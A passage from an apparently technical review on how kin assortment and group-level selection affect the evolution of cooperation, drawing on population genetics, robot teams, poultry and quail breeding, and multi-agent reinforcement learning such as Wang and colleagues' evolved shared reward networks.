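But offspring that stay close also compete with each other. In *Altruism in viscous populations*, Taylor (1992) calculated the net effect for a population divided into many groups of n adults. Each helper loses c offspring and adds B offspring to its group, shared equally among all n adults, including itself. Each offspring stays in the group with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one. The offspring in each group then compete for its n places.

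Let R be the relatedness between a helper and a random offspring born in its group. The net effect of helping on the helper's type is

−c + BR − s²(B − c)R

The first two terms are the helper's loss and the group's gain. The last term arises because the B − c extra offspring each stay in the group with probability s and displace others, which were born there with probability s.

R depends on s too. Two random offspring in a group have the same parent with probability 1/n. Otherwise, their parents were both born in the group with probability s², in which case their relatedness is again R. This gives

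R = 1/n + s²R(n − 1)/n

Substituting this into the net effect shows that helping spreads only if B/n > c, whatever the value of s. That is the same condition as for random groups. With n = 5, B = 3, c = 1 and 90% of offspring staying, R is 0.57. The first two terms sum to 0.70, but the competition term is −0.92, so helping declines.

Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer if relatedness is measured against local competitors, as *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) proposes. In the example, a displaced offspring's average relatedness to the helper is 0.81 × 0.57 = 0.46. Scott and Wild's formula then gives r = (0.57 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46) = 0.2, which is 1/n.

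Whitlock (2011) points out that the cancellation is exact only under restrictive conditions. Taylor found that the timing of help matters. If each adult has k offspring that help each other just before they disperse, the condition for helping to spread is still B/n > c, but the benefit is now split among kn offspring. Each helper gets back only B/(kn), so helping can spread even when the helper gets back much less than c. The bacteria that Chuang and colleagues grew from a few founders and then pooled also benefited from helping before they mixed.

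Kanwal and Gardner (2022) found another exception in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*. If offspring are more likely to leave crowded groups, the extra offspring that helping produces move away instead of displacing relatives. With five adults per group and 60% of dispersers dying on the way, their formula shows that helping can spread at cost-benefit ratios up to 0.45, compared with 0.2 in Taylor's model.

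### Replacement rules for training

The same problem arises when a training process arranges agents in a network where each one plays with and replaces only its neighbours. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) compared four rules for replacing agents. The table gives the results for large networks in which every agent has k neighbours and payoffs have little effect on fitness.

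| Agent that gives way | Agent that supplies the copy | When selection favours prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent, at random | One of its neighbours, by high score | b/c > k |
| A neighbour of the supplier, by low score | Any agent, at random | b/c > k |
| A neighbour of the supplier, at random | Any agent, by high score | Never |
| Any agent, by low score | One of its neighbours, at random | Never |

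Under the first two rules, an agent competes mainly with its neighbours' neighbours, which are less closely related to it than the neighbours it helps. Under the other two, it competes with the neighbours it helps. Deleting the worst agent in the population and filling the gap with a random neighbour removes the advantage of living among relatives.

Small details of a rule can also change the result. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets the first rule as social learning, in which a random agent adopts the strategy of a neighbour with a high score. According to *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, the threshold rises to k + 2 if the agent also considers keeping its own strategy. On a ring, where k is 2, prosocial agents with b = 3 and c = 1 have the advantage only under the first version.

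Standard population training, including the algorithm that Borghi and colleagues analyse, avoids local competition because it draws replacements from the whole population. But this also scatters each agent's copies across the population, so randomly matched co-players are unrelated. A designer can get both relatedness and population-wide competition by selecting founders from the whole population, filling each group with clones of one founder, and pooling all the agents again after play.

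Mutation should come before cloning, so that a selfish mutation in a founder produces a whole group of selfish agents, who get no help from each other. A selfish mutation after cloning puts a single free-rider among prosocial agents. If each clone learns separately, learning can also turn one of them into a free-rider, so cloning protects only the parts of an agent that learning does not change.

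### Self-play and shared weights

In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself. With *shared weights*, a single network controls every agent in a group. If several networks compete on the scores they earn with their own copies, relatedness is 1. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a prosocial network scores 2 with its copies and a selfish one scores 0, so selection removes selfish variants.

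If all agents share one network, there are no variants to select between, so the outcome depends on learning. Sharing weights is not enough to produce helping. If each copy learns from its own reward and treats its co-players' actions as fixed, the shared network learns to defect in the public goods game, just as separate networks do. It learns to contribute if it is trained on a team reward instead.

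Training with copies also leaves an agent's behaviour towards strangers untested. A network that always helps and one that stops helping once its partner defects both score 2 per round with their own copies, so self-play cannot distinguish them. Over ten rounds with a selfish stranger, the first loses 10 points and the second loses 1.

In tests, language models' behaviour with copies of themselves poorly predicted their behaviour with other models. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), three larger models always cooperated with their own copies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When paired with a smaller model that nearly always defected, each ended up in mutual defection, avoiding lasting exploitation but losing the gains from cooperation. Renaming the moves "Circle" and "Square" also cut cooperation between copies from around 90–100%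 to between 36% and 52%.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found less flexible behaviour in five other models. Six players could pay into a shared pool over ten rounds and risked losing their savings if the pool missed a target. When all six were copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. But when scripted partners made every contribution a pure loss, none of the five consistently stopped contributing. In mixed groups where the other players contributed exactly an equal share, a single player that withheld its last contribution often caused the group to miss the target.

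Training with more varied partners can help agents learn to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained only against one other learner ended up defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that also trained against a varied pool of opponents learned to cooperate, because they had a reason to work out what kind of partner they faced.

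A designer can add selfish partners without giving up the protection of relatedness. If an agent plays its copies in some episodes and fixed selfish opponents in the rest, the share of episodes with copies takes the place of r in Hamilton's rule. With b = 3 and c = 1, unconditional helpers keep their advantage as long as that share is above one third. An agent that stops helping selfish opponents does better still, so selection favours telling partners apart. But evolution may not find this behaviour. André and Nolfi's robots met a clone half the time and a random partner otherwise for 1,000 generations, then only random partners for another 1,000, and did not evolve reciprocity.

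## Scoring and copying teams instead of individuals

A designer can decide who plays with whom, by filling teams with clones or with unrelated agents, separately from deciding whether to copy agents based on their own scores (*individual selection*) or their team's score (*team selection*). Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) compared all four combinations in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*.

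### Four breeding schemes and three tasks

Each population had 100 teams of ten simulated robots. A robot's genome, a string of 256 bits, set the 32 connection weights of its neural network. Every generation, the program replaced the whole population with offspring, choosing parents with probability proportional to their scores. It occasionally combined the genomes of two parents, and it flipped each bit of the new genome with a probability of 5%.

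| Scheme | Parents | Use of each new genome |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned teams, individual selection | Any two robots, by their own scores | Fills all ten places in a team |
| Cloned teams, team selection | Two teams, by total score | Fills all ten places in a team |
| Mixed teams, individual selection | Any two robots, by their own scores | Fills one place in a team |
| Mixed teams, team selection | A random member from each of two teams, with the teams chosen by total score | Fills one place in a team |

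The robots searched a square arena 50 centimetres wide for tokens to take to a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but it took at least two to move a large one. There were three tasks.

- **No cooperation needed.** The arena held six small tokens, each worth one point to the robot that delivered it.
- **Cooperation without a cost.** The arena held four large tokens, each worth one point to every member of the team, including those that had not helped.
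- **Costly cooperation.** The arena held six small and four large tokens, with the same payments as before.

In the task that disadvantages cooperators, a large token earns the team ten points and a small one earns it one. The two robots that carry a large token get no more for it than the other eight, which can collect small tokens in the meantime. Robots that ignore the large tokens therefore outscore their cooperating team-mates.

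### What the robots evolved

The researchers ran each scheme 20 times on each task, for 300 generations, and then tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times.

When the task needed no cooperation, mixed teams under individual selection did best and came close to the maximum score. They had an advantage because a population of mixed teams tries out 1,000 genomes per generation, while a population of cloned teams tries out only 100. When the researchers equalised the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome, this lead disappeared. Mixed teams under team selection did worst with or without the correction.

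When the task needed cooperation but cooperating put a robot at no disadvantage, the best cloned teams scored up to 70% higher than the best mixed teams. Individual and team selection gave similar results in mixed teams, because every member received the same points and a robot's score did not reflect its own contribution. The researchers then equalised the number of genomes again and gave five points to each of the two carriers instead of one point to everybody. Individual selection then beat team selection in mixed teams, but cloned teams still did better than either. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team has a harder problem because it must coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation.

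Cloned teams also scored highest in the costly task. Mixed teams had similar total scores under both kinds of selection, but under individual selection they collected most of the small tokens and very few large ones. Teams under the other three schemes collected a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones.

A further experiment showed how much this depended on who received the points. Mixed teams evolved under individual selection for 300 generations, with five points going to each carrier of a large token, and came to favour large tokens. The researchers then gave one point per large token to every team member instead. A large token was still worth ten points to the team, but by generation 500 the robots favoured small tokens and team scores had fallen. Some cooperation remained, apparently because the robots' simple networks could not reliably tell the two kinds of token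 apart.

Selecting teams instead of individuals made no significant difference to cloned teams in any task, even when only the top 30% could become parents. Clones share a genome, so differences in score between team-mates cannot favour one genome over another.

Waibel and colleagues recommend mixed teams with individual selection for tasks that need no cooperation, and cloned teams for tasks that do need it or when the designer can't tell in advance how much cooperation a task needs. The population should contain many cloned teams to make up for the smaller number of genomes. They advise against team selection in mixed teams for all three kinds of task. None of the tasks rewarded a division of labour, and a different scheme might work better for teams of specialists.

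### How free-riders share a team's success

The Price equation helps to explain why team selection worked so poorly in mixed teams. Under team selection, every member of a team leaves the same number of copies on average, so the prosocial share inside a team does not change and the within-group term is zero. Only the between-group term remains:

w̄Δp = (B − c)Var(g) = p(1 − p)(B − c)F

This is positive whenever B exceeds c and the teams differ at all. Team selection therefore favours prosocial agents even in random teams, where individual selection favours selfish ones. The speed of selection is proportional to F, which is 1/n in random teams and 1 in cloned teams. For the public goods game with n = 5, B = 3 and c = 1, dividing w̄Δp by p(1 − p) gives the following values.

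| Team composition | Individual selection | Team selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | B/n − c = −0.4 | (B − c)/n = 0.4 |
| Cloned | B − c = 2 | B − c = 2 |

With ten members per team, the values are −0.7 and 0.2 for random teams, while both stay at 2 for cloned teams. The robots' costly task was not exactly this game, but it showed the same pattern, with cooperation failing only in mixed teams under individual selection.

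An advantage as small as 0.4 points may not save a rare prosocial agent. Suppose a population of 50 agents in ten random teams contains one prosocial agent, and every agent receives 1 extra point so that no score is negative. The prosocial agent's team averages 1.4 points per member and the other teams average 1. If the process draws 50 copies of individual agents in proportion to their team scores, the prosocial agent leaves about 1.35 copies on average, as does each of the four free-riders on its team. It has about a 26% chance of leaving none. If all its teammates were its clones, the team would average 3 points. Drawing ten whole teams in proportion to their scores would then produce 2.5 copies of this team on average, with a 6% chance of none.

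Like cloning, team selection protects only the parts of an agent that learning does not change, such as a separate reward module scored by team results.

### The noise in a team score

A team's score is a noisy measure of any one member because it also depends on all the others. Suppose half of all agents are prosocial and teams form at random, again with B = 3 and c = 1. One contribution adds 2 points to the team's total, regardless of team size. Chance variation in the other n − 1 members gives the total a standard deviation of √(n − 1) points.

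The table compares two otherwise random teams, one with a particular prosocial agent and one with a selfish agent in its place.

| Team size | Effect of one contribution | Standard deviation due to other members | Chance that the prosocial agent's team scores lower | Random teams needed to cut the noise to 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 14% | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 24% | 36 |
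| 50 | 2 | 7 | 38% | 196 |

The last column assumes that the agent gets new team-mates each time. More trials with the same team-mates don't help. The robot teams, for example, played ten trials per generation, which averaged out the effect of lucky starting positions but not the effect of having good team-mates.

Animal breeders have the same problem when they judge animals by the output of a whole pen. In *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) describe an animal's *total breeding value*, the sum of its inherited effects on its own output and on that of all its pen-mates. They measure a selection method's accuracy by the correlation between the score it uses and this total value. In the five-player game, the equivalent for a contribution is −0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 2, or B − c.

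Ellen and colleagues' formula for the accuracy of group selection contains the factor [1 + (n − 1)r]/n, which is F. If scores vary only because members are of different types, the accuracy is the square root of F, which is 0.45 for random teams of five, 0.32 for random teams of ten and 1 for clones. They conclude that group selection is efficient only if group members are sufficiently related.

Breeders can also combine the two kinds of score by adding a fraction of each group-mate's output to the animal's own. In random teams of five, selection favours prosocial agents when each team-mate's score counts for more than one sixth of its value (0.4/2.4).

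### Hens selected by the cage

The best-known use of group selection in farm animals began in 1982. Hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill each other, so farmers usually trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir (1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*) left the hens' beaks intact, housed each cockerel's daughters together, and selected or rejected each family as a group to improve both survival and egg production.

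| Measure over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer, since average survival doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by about a third. By generation 6, mortality was about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). These figures don't rule out that changes in care or conditions over the years contributed, because the unselected hens lived in single cages throughout.

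*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) describes a later experiment that compared three lines at the same time in the same kinds of cage: the group-selected line, an unselected line from the same original stock, and a later sample of the commercial line that had supplied this stock. Breeders had continued to select the commercial line for output in single-bird cages. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that in single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs and the unselected hens the fewest. In cages of twelve, the group-selected hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens in the twelve-hen cages had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the commercial ones.

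The difference between 20% and 54% is the better evidence for group selection, because those two lines had the same origin and differed mainly in how Muir bred them. The 89% could also reflect other changes the commercial breeders made.

Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, use the hens to argue for evaluating scientists in groups. The commercial breeders had measured each hen's output in a cage of its own, so the comparison doesn't establish the paper's claim that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest. It suggests instead that selecting animals by how they perform alone can make them worse companions. The equivalent in population training is to score agents on solitary tasks and then run them together.

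Testing hens alone misses their effects on cage-mates. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* reports that these effects account for 33–76% of the heritable variation in survival time among hens with intact beaks.

### Relatives in the same cage

Breeders can get some of the same benefit without selecting whole families. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, bred two lines of quail for weight at 43 days. They ranked individual birds in both lines with the same statistical method. The only difference was that one line lived in cages of 16 birds with the same father, and the other lived in cages of 16 birds from different families.

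Over 17 rounds of selection, quail in family cages gained 1.30 grams per round, compared with 0.13 grams in mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in family cages and 8.5% in mixed ones. Kin selection helps explain the difference, because a quail in a family cage can harm only its relatives. The statistical method strengthened this effect because it used relatives' weights to judge each bird, so birds in family cages were judged partly on how their cage performed.

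Another option is to directly score the harm individuals do to others. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a paper on rabbits, describes an earlier quail experiment that bred one line only for birds' effects on their own weight and another also for their effects on cage-mates. The second line gained about half a gram per hatch, while the first gained nothing and its mortality rose.

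Selecting whole families reduces genetic variety quickly, because only a few families supply the next generation. Muir and colleagues estimate that group selection would give the fastest gains in their quail, but that putting 20% of the weight on the group would produce nearly the same gains with less inbreeding.

### Flour beetles and the choice of measure

The hens became less harmful to each other because cages with fewer deaths produced more eggs. Other measures of group success can reward harm. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred some lines of red flour beetles from whole groups with the most beetles and others from whole groups with the fewest. Selection for small groups favoured traits such as cannibalism.

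Cannibalism effectively keeps a beetle population small. In tests by the entomologists Flinn and Campbell, larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females ate seven and adult males ate two. A cannibal gets a meal at the expense of its group-mates, so it is selfish in the ordinary sense. But when the experimenter prefers small groups, the damage it does makes its group more likely to be selected.

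Goodnight's *Multilevel selection* (2005) lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, including Wade's and Muir's, all of which produced a significant response. Most of the traits had no obvious connection with altruism. They included the leaf area of cress plants, the rate at which beetles left their container and the acidity of microbial communities. The studies therefore provide strong evidence that selecting groups changes groups, but little evidence of how often the change makes members more helpful.

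Individual selection, by contrast, sometimes moved a trait in the wrong direction. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) describes plants whose leaves became smaller after selection for large leaves, and beetles that became less likely to emigrate after selection for emigration. The individuals that score best may do so by hindering their neighbours, and their offspring then hinder one another when they make up the population.

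A group's success can also depend on a particular combination of members. Goodnight selected communities of two beetle species for the population size or emigration rate of one of them, and the communities responded. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. When he paired each selected species with unselected beetles of the other species, the differences in emigration returned but those in population size did not. The differences in population size therefore depended on having both species that had evolved together. A training process that breaks up a successful team and copies its members into new ones can lose an advantage that depends on the combination, while copying the whole team would preserve it.

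A group measure can seem to reward helpfulness and still improve when the group loses its weakest members. If Muir had selected cages only by eggs per surviving hen per day, a cage's score could have risen when its poorest layers died. Eggs per hen housed avoids this problem, because a dead hen still counts in the average but lays nothing more. Similarly, in the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues recorded a weight of zero for every bird that died before weighing. A training process has the same problem if it averages scores only over the agents still active at the end of an episode. Giving eliminated agents a score of zero for the time they miss fixes this.

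## Evolving a shared reward function in deep reinforcement learning

In the robot experiments, the program copied each genome as a whole, so the same score applied to all of it. If an agent has separate parts, each part can be selected using a different score. Wang and colleagues gave each agent a *policy network*, which chooses its actions, and a *reward network*, which computes an extra reward that the agent learns from. In one version of their system, the training process copies policy networks according to how well individual agents do, and reward networks according to how well whole groups do. Their 2019 experiment is the most direct test so far of assortment and group-level selection in deep reinforcement learning.

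### Two apple-gathering games

Both games take place on a grid where five players earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Each player sees only a 15 × 15 window centred on itself.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field some distance from a river that gradually fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing beyond a critical level. Each episode starts with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so nobody eats until someone cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the field, while anyone can eat the apples that result.

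*Harvest* requires restraint instead of work. Apples regrow faster near other apples, and a spot with none within a certain radius stays bare. A player that eats the last apples in a patch gets the whole immediate gain but bears only part of the later loss.

Players can also tag one another, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target. Tagging lets players punish free-riders, but each tag lowers the group's total by 51 points.

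Other researchers have checked that both games are social dilemmas for learning agents. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a 2018 test of Cleanup in which Edward Hughes and colleagues prevented some agents from cleaning and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. Agents in a group of five cooperators earned more than agents in a group of five defectors, but a lone defector among four cooperators earned more still. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a seven-player version of Harvest in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. Each additional cooperator raised the group's total, but an agent earned more by defecting however many of the others cooperated.

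### A reward that depends on the other players

At every step, the reward network adds an *intrinsic reward*, u, to the agent's own points:

u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is a list of five numbers that measure how well each player is doing, with the agent's own number first. The terms w₁·f and w₂·f are differently weighted sums of these numbers. The network has only 14 parameters: the ten weights in w₁ and w₂, plus b₁, b₂, v₁ and v₂. Evolution adjusts them in steps of 0.1.

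In the *backward-looking* version, each player's number is a fading total of its recent points:

e(t) = 0.975 × e(t − 1) + points at step t

An apple adds 1 to a player's total when the player eats it, and its contribution fades to about half after 27 steps. A player that eats one apple every ten steps has an average total of 4. Because the contributions fade gradually, players can be compared even though they eat at different moments.

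Suppose v₁ is 0.1, v₂ and b₁ are zero, and w₁ gives every player a weight of 1. If an agent cleans while two others each eat an apple every ten steps, it receives an intrinsic reward of about 0.8 per step. If it stops cleaning and the apples run out, the reward falls to about 0.06 within 100 steps of the last apple. The agent therefore has a reason to clean even if it never eats.

Willis and colleagues' experiments suggest roughly how much weight agents must give other players' apples in order to cooperate. Their agents kept a share s of their own reward and divided the rest equally among the other six players. The researchers lowered s step by step until groups that had learned to be selfish became fully cooperative. This happened at about 0.29 in Harvest and 0.25 in Cleanup, so another player's apple had to count for about 40% as much as the agent's own in Harvest and 50% in Cleanup.

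### Five ways to combine matchmaking and reward networks

Wang and colleagues ran 500 episodes in parallel with a population of 50 agents, so each agent played in about 50 episodes at a time. They varied who played with whom and where the reward network came from. The table shows the results for backward-looking networks.

| Matchmaking | Reward network | Score that decides how often it is copied | Result |
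|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | Group total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | – | Same as random matching without a network |
| Assortative | One per agent | The agent's own return | Very high in both games |
| Random | One for all five players | The group's total return | As high as assortative matching with networks |

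In Harvest, a group collects 400 points if everyone eats as fast as possible and strips the field. The two successful arrangements also matched a hand-designed reward from Hughes et al. (2018), which penalises agents for earning more or less than others.

Individual reward networks fail under random matching for the same reason that prosocial agents fail in the public goods game. Wang and colleagues observe that these networks tended to evolve selfishly.

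Assortative matching ranked agents by recent cooperativeness and grouped those of similar rank. This sorting helped only when agents also had a reward network, which learning could not change. Without that network, an agent learns only from its own apples and penalties, so it has no reason to keep cleaning, whoever its partners are.

The ranking relied on measurements that agents outside a simulation would rarely have. In Cleanup, the system counted the steps each agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it counted an agent as cooperative if its return was below the average of all players. The Harvest measure is crude because it also counts agents as cooperative when they are bad at finding apples or have been tagged by others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents in such games cannot normally observe honest signals of cooperativeness, and they designed the shared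 network to work without them.

### Why sharing protects a prosocial reward network

In the shared version, reward networks form a separate population. For each episode, the system draws one reward network for all five players and picks their policy networks at random. Selfish and prosocial reward networks therefore never appear in the same episode, so the selfish ones cannot exploit the prosocial ones during play. Assortment is complete among reward networks (r = 1), although policy networks mix at random.

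In the five-player public goods game with B = 3 and c = 1, a shared reward network that makes all five players contribute earns its group 10 points, and one that makes nobody contribute earns it 0. If each player instead had its own network and groups were matched at random, the selfish network would lead by 0.4 points per agent.

The shared version both gave all five players the same reward network and scored that network on the group's total return. The theory suggests that sharing matters more. When all players have the same reward network, their average return is one fifth of the total, so scoring the network on one random player's return would favour the same networks, only with more noise. Team selection likewise made no significant difference to cloned robot teams. Scoring individual networks on the group's total without sharing them would amount to team selection in random teams,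 which in the example gives prosocial networks an advantage of 0.4 points instead of 2. Wang and colleagues tested neither combination, so their results don't separate the two effects.

The separation between the networks is also incomplete, because each policy network trains under many different reward networks. Habits learned under a prosocial reward network can therefore benefit a group playing under a selfish one. This can narrow the prosocial network's lead but should not reverse it, since the selfish network does nothing to encourage cleaning. Policy networks also receive the latest intrinsic reward as an input, so they can behave differently under different reward networks.

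### Policies that still compete individually

Sharing does not give policy networks the same protection, because the process copies them according to their own agents' returns. A policy that cleans less than its co-players therefore tends to leave more copies. Cleaning probably survives because copies of a free-riding policy continue to train under the shared reward and can learn to clean.

The process also evolves each agent's learning rate according to individual return, which could weaken this safeguard by favouring agents that respond slowly to the intrinsic reward. Selection on policies would then gradually reduce the effect of selection on reward networks.

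Division of labour creates another difficulty. In one of Willis and colleagues' trained groups, a player became a full-time cleaner that ate no apples and received only a share of the others' rewards. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, such a specialist would have a fitness of zero or less, because fitness ignores the intrinsic reward. The evolutionary process would replace it with a copy of an agent that eats, even though the group depended on its work. Agents that take turns cleaning avoid this problem.

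Scoring reward networks by the group's total also does not favor those that spread the work evenly. Wang and colleagues found that returns tended to be less equal in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the total was high. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, a later study, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents on Cleanup with several hand-designed rewards. The most productive groups gathered 1,530 apples per episode, but their two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. When the reward instead penalized agents for earning more or less than others, agents in one version of the training divided both apples and cleaning almost equally, but their total was about 12% lower.

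Wang and colleagues note that their method differs from standard multilevel selection because each policy network (the lower-level unit) constantly switches between reward networks (the higher-level units). They compare this to bacteria that acquire plasmids, small pieces of DNA that move between cells, and to human groups that share a cultural norm, which can spread independently of how well individual members do.

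### What the reward networks evolved to value

The best reward networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights (v₁ and v₂) evolved to nearly zero. The remaining half of the network gave agents an intrinsic reward when players did well. Wang and colleagues conclude that finding others' rewards rewarding was enough to solve this game.

In Harvest, both output weights became large but had opposite signs. Such a network can reward apple-eating up to a point and penalise it beyond that. For example, if x is a weighted sum of the players' recent points, the function max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 3) rises until x reaches 3 and then falls. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to keep others from taking too many apples. They based this interpretation on the evolved weights and did not test it by altering the networks.

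The ten weights inside the network were positive but otherwise arbitrary. The system drew co-players at random, so the second player in the list was no different on average from the fifth, and there was little pressure to treat them differently.

Wang and colleagues also tested a *forward-looking* version, which replaced recent points with each agent's own estimate of the points it would soon earn. Shared networks of this kind beat the baseline but were generally less stable and less successful than backward-looking ones. A likely reason is that the intrinsic reward is misleading until the agents have learned to predict their points, whereas recent points are accurate from the start. In Harvest, forward-looking networks also led to more tagging and less equal returns. Individual networks also led to more tagging in Harvest, which helps explain their lower totals, since eight tags cancel out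 the 400 points that even an unrestrained group collects.

The forward-looking version did very well when the researchers let one agent's learning adjust the other agents' estimates, but they set this result aside because the agents then no longer learned separately. Work on forward-looking rewards has continued. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) applies a designed mixture of altruism and fairness to expected future returns in both games, partly because players receive their rewards at different times.

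### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

Few researchers have followed up directly on the evolution of shared reward networks, and there seems to be no published replication. But later work addresses some of the experiment's assumptions separately.

Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent has perfect knowledge of the others' rewards, to keep the effects of evolution separate from the quality of the signals. They proposed noisy or deceptive signals as a next step. Mohamed and colleagues instead removed the assumption by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then apply the same model to the other agents' observations and actions. An agent that has eaten apples can therefore estimate how much another agent gains from eating one.

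In Cleanup, agents with these estimates gathered about as many apples as agents that knew the true rewards. In Harvest, the best of them doubled the total of purely selfish learners, but agents that knew the true rewards did even better. When each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window, a simple concern for others still worked, but aversion to unequal returns failed, mainly because agents misjudged how well others would do in parts of the map they couldn't see.

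These results suggest that cooperation does not require perfect knowledge of rewards. But the agents had access to one another's observations and actions during training, and the researchers set the social preferences by hand. It is an open question whether evolution would find useful reward networks from estimated rewards.

Free-riding can also look harmless to agents that lack information. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current language models on open-ended versions of both games, and none fully resolved either dilemma. Its agents observe only their own apple rewards, so they may credit a good result to their own harvesting and overlook the group's cleaning.

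### When sharing is optional

The designer also forces all five players to use the same reward network. An agent that could choose would do better with a private, selfish network, earning 2.4 points instead of 2 in the public goods example. If the process copied private networks according to their own agents' returns, selfish ones would spread. Wang and colleagues never introduced a player with a private, selfish network.

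*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), an earlier paper by Willis and colleagues, raises this objection to intrinsic rewards in general. Because these rewards count things beyond the game's payoffs, a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt them. The paper instead proposes that agents voluntarily agree to exchange part of the real reward. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which uses language models to write cooperative programs for Cleanup, acknowledges a similar limitation. Its programs cooperate because the search optimises them jointly, and an individually rational player might still deviate.

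The closest follow-up to the shared network has the same gap. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) evolved a table of rewards and punishments that every member of a group applies to the others according to their roles. Individuals learn which role gives them the highest payoff. The evolutionary process keeps a random change to the table only if it raises the group's average payoff minus a small penalty for each rule.

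In one of the games, individuals can hunt, forage, guard the settlement or clean up waste, but guarding and cleaning earn nothing. One evolved table required hunters to fine foragers and pay cleaners, so self-interested learners took up cleaning. Groups with evolved tables outperformed both selfish learners and learners that maximised their neighbours' payoffs. The method was less reliable in a game about a shared pasture. When the process penalised complexity, only four of 30 runs in one of the game's five settings, and seven of 30 in another, found rules that kept the pasture alive.

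Yaman and colleagues assume that everyone applies the table, including those it makes worse off. They justify this by supposing a second norm that requires people to enforce the first. They also model only one group and assume that selection between groups is strong enough to outweigh selection within them, so the simulation cannot show whether a group that refuses to reward its cleaners would do worse in competition with other groups.

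Tests with unfamiliar partners offer some indirect evidence on how agents trained to share rewards cope with free-riders. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained some agents on their own rewards and others on the group's average reward, then placed them with strangers. In a game where cooperating benefits an agent only if its partner cooperates too, two of the three learning algorithms did about equally well in training with either reward. With strangers, the agents trained on the group's reward scored closer to random, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

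In Cleanup, however, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random. Learning to clean at all was apparently the greater obstacle. These agents had no evolved reward networks, so the result only roughly indicates how Wang and colleagues' agents would perform.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes a harder version of this test, in which three free-riders join four trained agents in Cleanup. One good response is for all four to clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the free-riders can eat them and some are left when the cleaners return. Agents with a shared reward network could take the same test, first with their policies fixed and then with learning and copying switched on, to see whether cleaning persists.

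## Competition between teams and its effect on outsiders

Between 2018 and 2021, reinforcement learners in several games developed skilled teamwork by competing in teams. In most of these games, a player gained almost nothing by free-riding on its teammates, so prosocial agents needed little protection, and the results are only weak evidence that competition between groups provides it. When members can gain at their team's expense, competition can still make them cooperate, but agents outside the team may be worse off.

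### Rewards, scores and copying in team games

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. For each match, the system picked one agent, added three others of similar skill and split the four into teams at random. Wins were too rare to learn from directly, so each agent learned from 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up the flag or a teammate capturing it, with its own weight for each.

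Selection uses a rating based on match results, which treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings. If an agent's rating is too far below that of another agent drawn from the population, it copies that agent's network and event weights, with small random changes. The process therefore copies individuals based on team results. Waibel and colleagues' robots did badly under a similar scheme. This approach probably works better here because each agent plays hundreds of thousands of matches with changing partners, and because the rating accounts for how good those partners were, so a free-rider gets little credit for wins by strong teammates.

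Evolving the weights improved teamwork. When two copies of an agent collected flags with no opponents, agents with evolved weights scored 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for similar agents that learned from the game's standard points.

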